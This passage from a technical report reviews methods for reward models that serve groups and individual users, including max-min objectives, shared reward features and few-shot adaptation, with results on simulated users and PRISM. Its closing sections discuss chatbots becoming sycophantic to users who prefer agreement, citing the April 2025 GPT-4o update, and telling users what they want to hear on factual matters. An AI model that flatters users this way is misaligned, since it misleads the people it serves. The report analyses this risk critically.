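The groups in the first row are equal in size. The clustering method sorted all the simulated annotators correctly after four rounds. On the same pair of groups, the max-min policy beat the original language model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A policy trained on pooled data with a 10:1 ratio beat the original model 55.1% and 45.1% of the time, respectively.

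That comparison probably overstates max-min's advantage, because its reward models appear to have been trained on equal numbers of annotators from each group. Against pooled training with equal groups, its advantage was 1.5 points for one group and 8 for the other. In the two other datasets, it was at most 3 points for any group. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. The advantage is in the same direction in all three datasets, but its size is measured imprecisely.

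Experiments with equal groups also miss a weakness of the method, which is that a separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated one of the original experiments with smaller minorities and found that max-min needed a minority share of about 20% to treat the two groups similarly. Their alternative learns a set of features from everyone's comparisons and gives each group its own weights on them. If both groups value correct answers, the larger group's comparisons help the smaller group's reward model recognise correctness.

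They tested both methods on film reviews and school maths problems. In the maths task, the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly wanted answers that teach by asking questions. The table shows the responses' average score by the minority's standards. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
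|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features helped most where the minority was small. On the maths problems, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, presumably because they had enough data and no longer gained from shared features that fitted the minority imperfectly. The separate models' maths score was higher with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on every group's error that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. But a group's weights must still be learned from its own choices, so sharing features cannot help a group that nobody sampled.

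The main objection to max-min is that it favours whichever group is hardest to please. *MPO* (2025) shows that the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the total as low as possible. A group of any size can therefore end up with all the weight. Suppose one policy gives a utility of 0.9 to 99% of users and 0.4 to the other 1%, and another gives everyone 0.5. Max-min picks the second, so 99 of every 100 users lose 0.4 each for one to gain 0.1. This might be justified if the minority's loss involved serious harm, but it is hard to defend for a difference in taste.

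Deciding which group is worst off is also a problem. The zero point of each group's rewards is arbitrary, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores would make it look much better off than the others. Mukherjee and colleagues restrict the form of the reward model to make scores comparable between groups. This gives a definite answer, but there is no basis in the annotators' choices for preferring that scale to another.

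A group can also have low rewards because its members choose inconsistently. Suppose careless annotators form their own cluster, and its reward model scores every response 0. Another group's reward model scores response A at 3 and response B at 0. The lower of the two groups' average rewards is then 0 under every policy, so max-min doesn't favour A, even though one group clearly wants it and the other doesn't mind. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a related result, that under their assumptions the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy spreads its probability most widely over different responses. Such a group may just have weak preferences. The result also depends on the zero point, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes its average reward but not its ideal policy.

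Measuring how far each group is from the best result it could get can reduce these problems. Suppose a policy gives one group 0.45 out of a possible 0.5 and another group 0.6 out of a possible 1. Max-min would prioritise the first group, which has almost nothing left to gain. Comparing the shortfalls, 0.05 and 0.4, would prioritise the second group instead. Any constant added to a group's rewards would also cancel out. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee for each group follows the same principle. The developer still has to put the groups' rewards in the same units, because a group that chooses more consistently will have larger gaps between its scores.

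## Adapting a reward model to a new user

A developer can give each user a separate reward instead of one compromise for everybody, but very few users make enough comparisons to train a reward model alone. *EXACT* (2026) includes a test of this with ten participants from PRISM, who had each made about 20 comparisons. Reward models fitted to one participant at a time were right 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the underlying language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

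The usual solution shares features across users, as SharedRep-RLHF does, but gives each person rather than each group a separate set of weights. The model learns the features from the annotators' comparisons and uses the new user's few comparisons only to estimate how much that user cares about each feature.

### Reward features

Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model. The reward that user u gives to a response is

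r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Here φ is a list of d features, computed by a language model that outputs d numbers instead of one, and w_u is the user's list of weights. Weights are positive for features the user likes and negative for features the user dislikes. Training learns the features and the annotators' weights together, so the data must show which comparisons came from the same annotator, but it need not identify the annotator. Nobody has to name the features or explain a choice. The developer has to keep d fairly small, because with too many features each annotator could end up with a separate set, and nothing would carry over to new people.

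When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the features. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(u prefers y to y′) = σ(w_u · [φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)])

The part in square brackets is now a list of known numbers, the user's choice is a yes or a no, and only the weights are unknown. Estimating them is therefore logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Its loss is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

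Suppose there are two features, detail and humour, and a new user makes eight comparisons. In four of them, response A is 1 point more detailed than B and equally funny, and the user picks A three times. In the other four, A is 1 point more detailed and also 1 point funnier, and the user picks A twice. The best-fitting weights reproduce both rates:

- σ(w_detail) = 3/4, so w_detail = log 3 = 1.10
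- σ(w_detail + w_humour) = 1/2, so w_humour = −1.10

This user likes detail and dislikes jokes. Suppose one response is 1 point more detailed and 1 point less funny than another, a kind of pair the user has never judged. The gap in reward is 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20, so the model predicts that the user will pick the more detailed response 90% of the time.

But eight comparisons are a weak basis for that prediction. If the user had picked A twice instead of three times in the first set, both weights would be zero and the prediction would be 50%. If the user had picked A all four times, the best-fitting weight for detail would be infinite. Developers therefore limit the weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which proposes the same architecture, penalises large weights. *LoRe*, a closely related method, requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1.

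### What the simulations found

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training comparisons. They replaced the original judgements with those of simulated users. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, so 8,192 different users were possible. A user always picked the response with the higher total score across these properties. In the standard setting, 60 simulated users acted as annotators and 500 others were held out for testing. The researchers did not give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn 32 features of its own.

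| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy on that user's other choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled reward model was right 62.6% of the time. Adapting the model with ten comparisons from a new user raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, but with five or fewer comparisons the adapted model did worse than the pooled one. A developer using this method would want to start with the pooled predictions and move away from them only as the user's comparisons accumulate.

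The advantage came from how the model learned its features. When the researchers took the pooled model's features and fitted new weights on them for each user, accuracy was 62.9%, about the same as with no adaptation. Features learned without regard to who made each choice had apparently lost the information that distinguishes users. Adapting a small neural network as well as the weights gave an accuracy of only 52% to 55%, probably because ten comparisons are too few to determine so many parameters.

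Given ten of a user's earlier choices, the large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o predicted the next one no better than chance. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the examples and judged responses by their usual standards, which had little to do with adverb counts. A further test supports this. When a simulated user always chose the response that GPT-4 scored as more helpful, Gemini was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with ten. Both models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer models.

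The researchers also used the adapted model for best-of-n selection, where it chose from up to 40 responses written by language models that had not produced the training data. Simulated users preferred its choices to the pooled model's, by a margin that grew with n.

In another set of experiments, public reward models stood in for people. Eight judged the responses in UltraFeedback and ten judged those in a second dataset, PersonalLLM. Each reward model in turn served as the new user and supplied 50 comparisons, while the others served as the annotators. The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the pooled model in most cases. But the researchers had first removed every comparison on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority, leaving those where personalisation can help most.

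No individual human user took part in any of these experiments. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that real people would benefit more, since training each stand-in on many people's choices had already averaged away some of their differences. That is plausible, but real people also contradict themselves, which neither the simulated users nor the reward models did.

### Other ways to represent a user

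Variational preference learning (VPL), from 2024, replaces the fitting step with a second neural network, an encoder, which turns a user's earlier comparisons into a short list of numbers. The reward model takes these numbers as an extra input alongside the response. Adapting to a new user requires no training, but its success depends on how well the encoder has learned to summarise people. According to Barreto and colleagues, VPL's original evaluation covered only new comparisons from known annotators. The four annotators were simulated, and each judged responses by one quality, such as honesty. VPL scored 61.5% on this test and the reward-feature model 61.6%. Other researchers have since tried VPL on new users.

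*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of a few prototype users. In the simpler of its two versions, each user has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers responses closer to it. This point is a weighted average of the prototypes' points, so adapting to a new user only requires estimating the weights from their comparisons. In the other version, the ideal point also depends on the prompt. A user who has made no comparisons can start with the average weights of all known users.

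PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices between summaries after seeing ten other comparisons from each user, close to the 92.8% it achieved for known users. A rival method based on DPO scored 91% for known users but only 55% for new ones, so good results on known users can be misleading. However, the choices were artificial. They came from a variant of OpenAI's summarisation data in which a majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority always preferred the shorter. Once a system has learned that preferences depend on length, one or two comparisons are enough to tell which group a new user belongs to.

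Reasoning reward models can adapt to a new user without fitting any parameters to that person. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a sample of someone's writing and two candidate responses, write an analysis of the style, and score each response. They first trained it to imitate a larger model's analyses, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for scoring the right response higher. On five authors absent from the training data, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the right response about 94% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did equally well without special training.

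This test uses new people, but it measures whether a model can recognise their writing style rather than their preferences. The "right" response was usually another text by the same author or a lightly reworded one, and the wrong response came from another author or a language model. No author chose between the two. The results show that a model can recognise a person's style from one sample, but a user who writes terse emails may still want a chatbot to explain things at length.

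### Results with real people

These tests now usually use data from real people in PRISM. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) used 1,287 of its participants in *One Adapts to Any*. They trained each model on half of the participants, adapted it to each person in the other half using some of that person's comparisons, and tested it on that person's remaining comparisons. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the participants. *LoRe* reported a very similar test the year before.

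Three of the methods in the table have not appeared earlier in this report. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a network to predict a user's next choice from their earlier ones. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) has a language model write a description of the user from those earlier choices, then use it to judge responses. Cai and colleagues' own method, meta reward modelling, gives each user their own weights on two shared reward functions. It learns starting weights so that one small adjustment improves predictions for a new user as much as possible, and its training emphasises the users whose choices it predicts worst.

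| Accuracy on new PRISM participants | Test in *LoRe* | Test by Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% |
| GPO | – | 64.2% |
| SynthesizeMe (fine-tuned) | – | 64.5% |
| Meta reward modelling | – | 64.9% |

In the later test, the best method beat the pooled model by 0.7 percentage points, but results varied by about as much from one random split to another. Meta reward modelling reached 65.2% accuracy when it started from a newer reward model, but the pooled model did not get the same upgrade. The other personalised methods tied with the pooled model or did worse.

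LoRe led by 10 points in its own test but trailed by about 1 point when Cai and colleagues tested it. I find the second result easier to believe. LoRe had fewer than four comparisons to adapt to each new participant, and in Barreto and colleagues' simulation a very similar design did worse than the pooled model even after five comparisons from perfectly consistent users. But Cai and colleagues were also promoting their own method, and researchers may tune rival methods less carefully. A replication by a group without a competing method would be stronger evidence than either result.

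More comparisons per person help a little. Both teams also used the original choices of 40 annotators from OpenAI's summarisation project, with 50 comparisons from each new annotator. In the setting with less training data, LoRe beat the pooled model by 6.2 points in its own test and by 0.8 points in Cai and colleagues' test. Meta reward modelling beat the pooled model by 1.2 points.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, offer an explanation for such small gains. They argue that personalisation can improve on a pooled model's accuracy only as far as the consistency of each person's own choices allows. They compared eight methods on three datasets. Only one dataset contained real people, the five most prolific annotators from the summarisation project. Each of the five agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, so personalisation could add little,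 and nearly all the methods tied. With simulated users designed to have opposing preferences, the methods differed by as much as 36%.

Dong and colleagues tested adaptation to new users only in simulation, using reward models in place of people. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a simulated user, GPO was nearly as accurate as a model trained on all of that user's data. It did no better than the pooled model on PRISM, where people provided far fewer comparisons and their preferences were less sharply opposed.

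PRISM's design may also hide some of the benefit of personalisation, because a pooled model can already pick up some differences between participants from the prompts they wrote. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* could not use PRISM directly, because its method needs several people to judge responses to the same prompts. Community Alignment is better suited to testing personalisation because it has these shared judgements and more conversations per person.

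Other benchmarks use participants selected in a way that favours personalisation. *SynthesizeMe!* built one from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. It kept only the users whose data looked most suitable for personalisation, which left 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383. A gain on this benchmark would be weak evidence that a method would help the other 99% of Chatbot Arena users.

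Average accuracy could hide large benefits for a minority, so Cai and colleagues also looked at the tenth of new participants whom each model predicted worst. Their own method was right about 38% of the time for its worst-predicted tenth, and the other methods did worse. Luck alone could produce this figure, so it doesn't show that these people have unusual tastes that every model gets backwards. If a model had a true accuracy of 65% for everyone, and each person had ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would score about 37%. Researchers would need many more comparisons from each person to identify those whom a model really predicts badly.

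All of these tests concern predictions about existing responses. A personalised chatbot also has to write new ones, and the people in a finished dataset are no longer available to judge them. *LoRe* notes that researchers usually use a language model as the judge instead, and that such judges tend to favour majority tastes.

### Too few comparisons

The evidence from PRISM suggests that a handful of comparisons is rarely enough, and most users will not volunteer thirty. One approach is to choose more informative comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* selects each user's comparisons for how much they are likely to reveal. We can learn a lot about how much a user values humour from a pair of responses that differ only in humour, but almost nothing from a pair in which one response is better in every way. Another approach is to start from a good guess, as meta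 reward modelling does, so that a user who answers few questions gets something close to the pooled model.

Both approaches reduce the number of comparisons a user must make, but neither makes the user more consistent. In the retest described earlier, people often chose differently three days later. If the eight comparisons in the example above came from someone that inconsistent, one choice could easily have gone the other way, which would have erased everything the model had learned.

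A user can also state a preference in the prompt. This takes one sentence instead of thirty comparisons, but it works only if the user knows what they want and the reward model can act on it. The best reward models in *RMGAP* picked the right response out of four only about half the time.

Each annotator also has to make several comparisons, despite the error bound in the previous section, because a model cannot learn how a person's choices relate to each other from only one of them.

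### Users unlike any annotator

Shared features can describe a new user only if the annotators differed in the right ways. Suppose every annotator gives detail twice as much weight as humour, with weights such as (2, 1) or (4, 2). The model then needs only one feature, which combines the two in that proportion. It cannot represent a user who likes detail and dislikes humour, however many comparisons that user makes.

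Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this requirement explicit in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, where their guarantees assume that annotators' weights are diverse enough to span every direction in the feature space. No annotator has to resemble the new user. If one annotator has weights (2, 1) and another has (1, 2), the model can learn both features. A new user's weights of (1, −1) are the first annotator's minus the second's, so logistic regression can find them even though both annotators liked humour, the second feature, and the new user dislikes it.

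Methods that allow only weighted averages cannot represent a user who dislikes humour, because any weighted average of (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives humour a positive weight. PAL's prototypes need not match actual annotators, but PAL still cannot represent a user whose ideal point falls outside the region between the prototypes. LoRe has a similar restriction.

Barreto and colleagues tested a mild mismatch by drawing simulated annotators and simulated users from populations with different shares of likes and dislikes. Both models became less accurate, the pooled one much more so. But everyone in that experiment judged responses by the same 13 properties. Fitting new weights cannot help a user who cares about a property that no annotator noticed, or that never varied between the responses the annotators saw.

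### Flattery and safety

A reward model that adapts to a user's choices will also adapt to the user's weaknesses. If someone reliably prefers replies that agree with them, the model gives agreement more weight, and the chatbot becomes more flattering to the people most susceptible to it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved an average over many users, whereas personalisation would remove even the restraint of other users' disapproval.

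Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, trained it further on one user's choices at a time, and tested it again on the first RewardBench. Its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%, a loss they call a "personalization tax". The large losses all came from training on simulated users, and training on the real summarisation annotators changed the scores very little.

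The experiment retrained whole reward models, which can overwrite what they know. A reward-feature model cannot forget how to recognise a dangerous answer in this way, because its features stay frozen. It can still learn to like one. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy, and a developer could give these the same weight for everyone:

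r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) + c · s(x, y)

Here s is a safety score and c is a weight that no user can change. Suppose the developer limits the personal part so that it differs by at most 3 points between any two responses, and a safe response scores 1 point higher on s than an unsafe one. With c = 4, the safe response's total score is always at least 1 point higher. This protection is only as reliable as s. Flattery is especially hard to score, as shown by the earlier attempts to correct it.

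Barreto and colleagues also argue that the language model itself is a safeguard, at least with best-of-n. If all its responses are accurate and decent, choosing among them can change only matters such as style. The argument weakens as the number of responses grows, because a reward model that scores flattery highly can pick a flattering response even if the set contains only one, as with the empty apologies described earlier. Training the policy on the personalised reward would remove this safeguard, since the policy could learn to write such responses more often.

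### Shared standards

Some questions should have the same answer whoever asks. A chatbot that tells each user what they want to hear about vaccines or an election result would satisfy its users' preferences and still do harm. Barreto and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both warn of echo chambers and political polarisation. Defenders of personalisation reply that a pooled model is also biased, towards the average, and that personalisation could give people with minority views a system that represents them, whereas a single reward would always favour the majority.

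These positions are compatible if developers personalise reward models on matters of taste but not on matters of fact. Barreto and colleagues propose data collection guidelines that separate legitimate disagreement on subjective matters from denial of facts or departures from widely held ethical norms. Such guidelines would treat the formality of a reply as a matter of taste and the correctness of a medication dose as a matter of fact, but they would not settle whether a chatbot should give a religious user and a secular user different advice about a divorce, because people disagree about whether that is a matter of taste. Someone has to draw the line before any user compares responses, and a developer who does so alone is again deciding for people who were not consulted.
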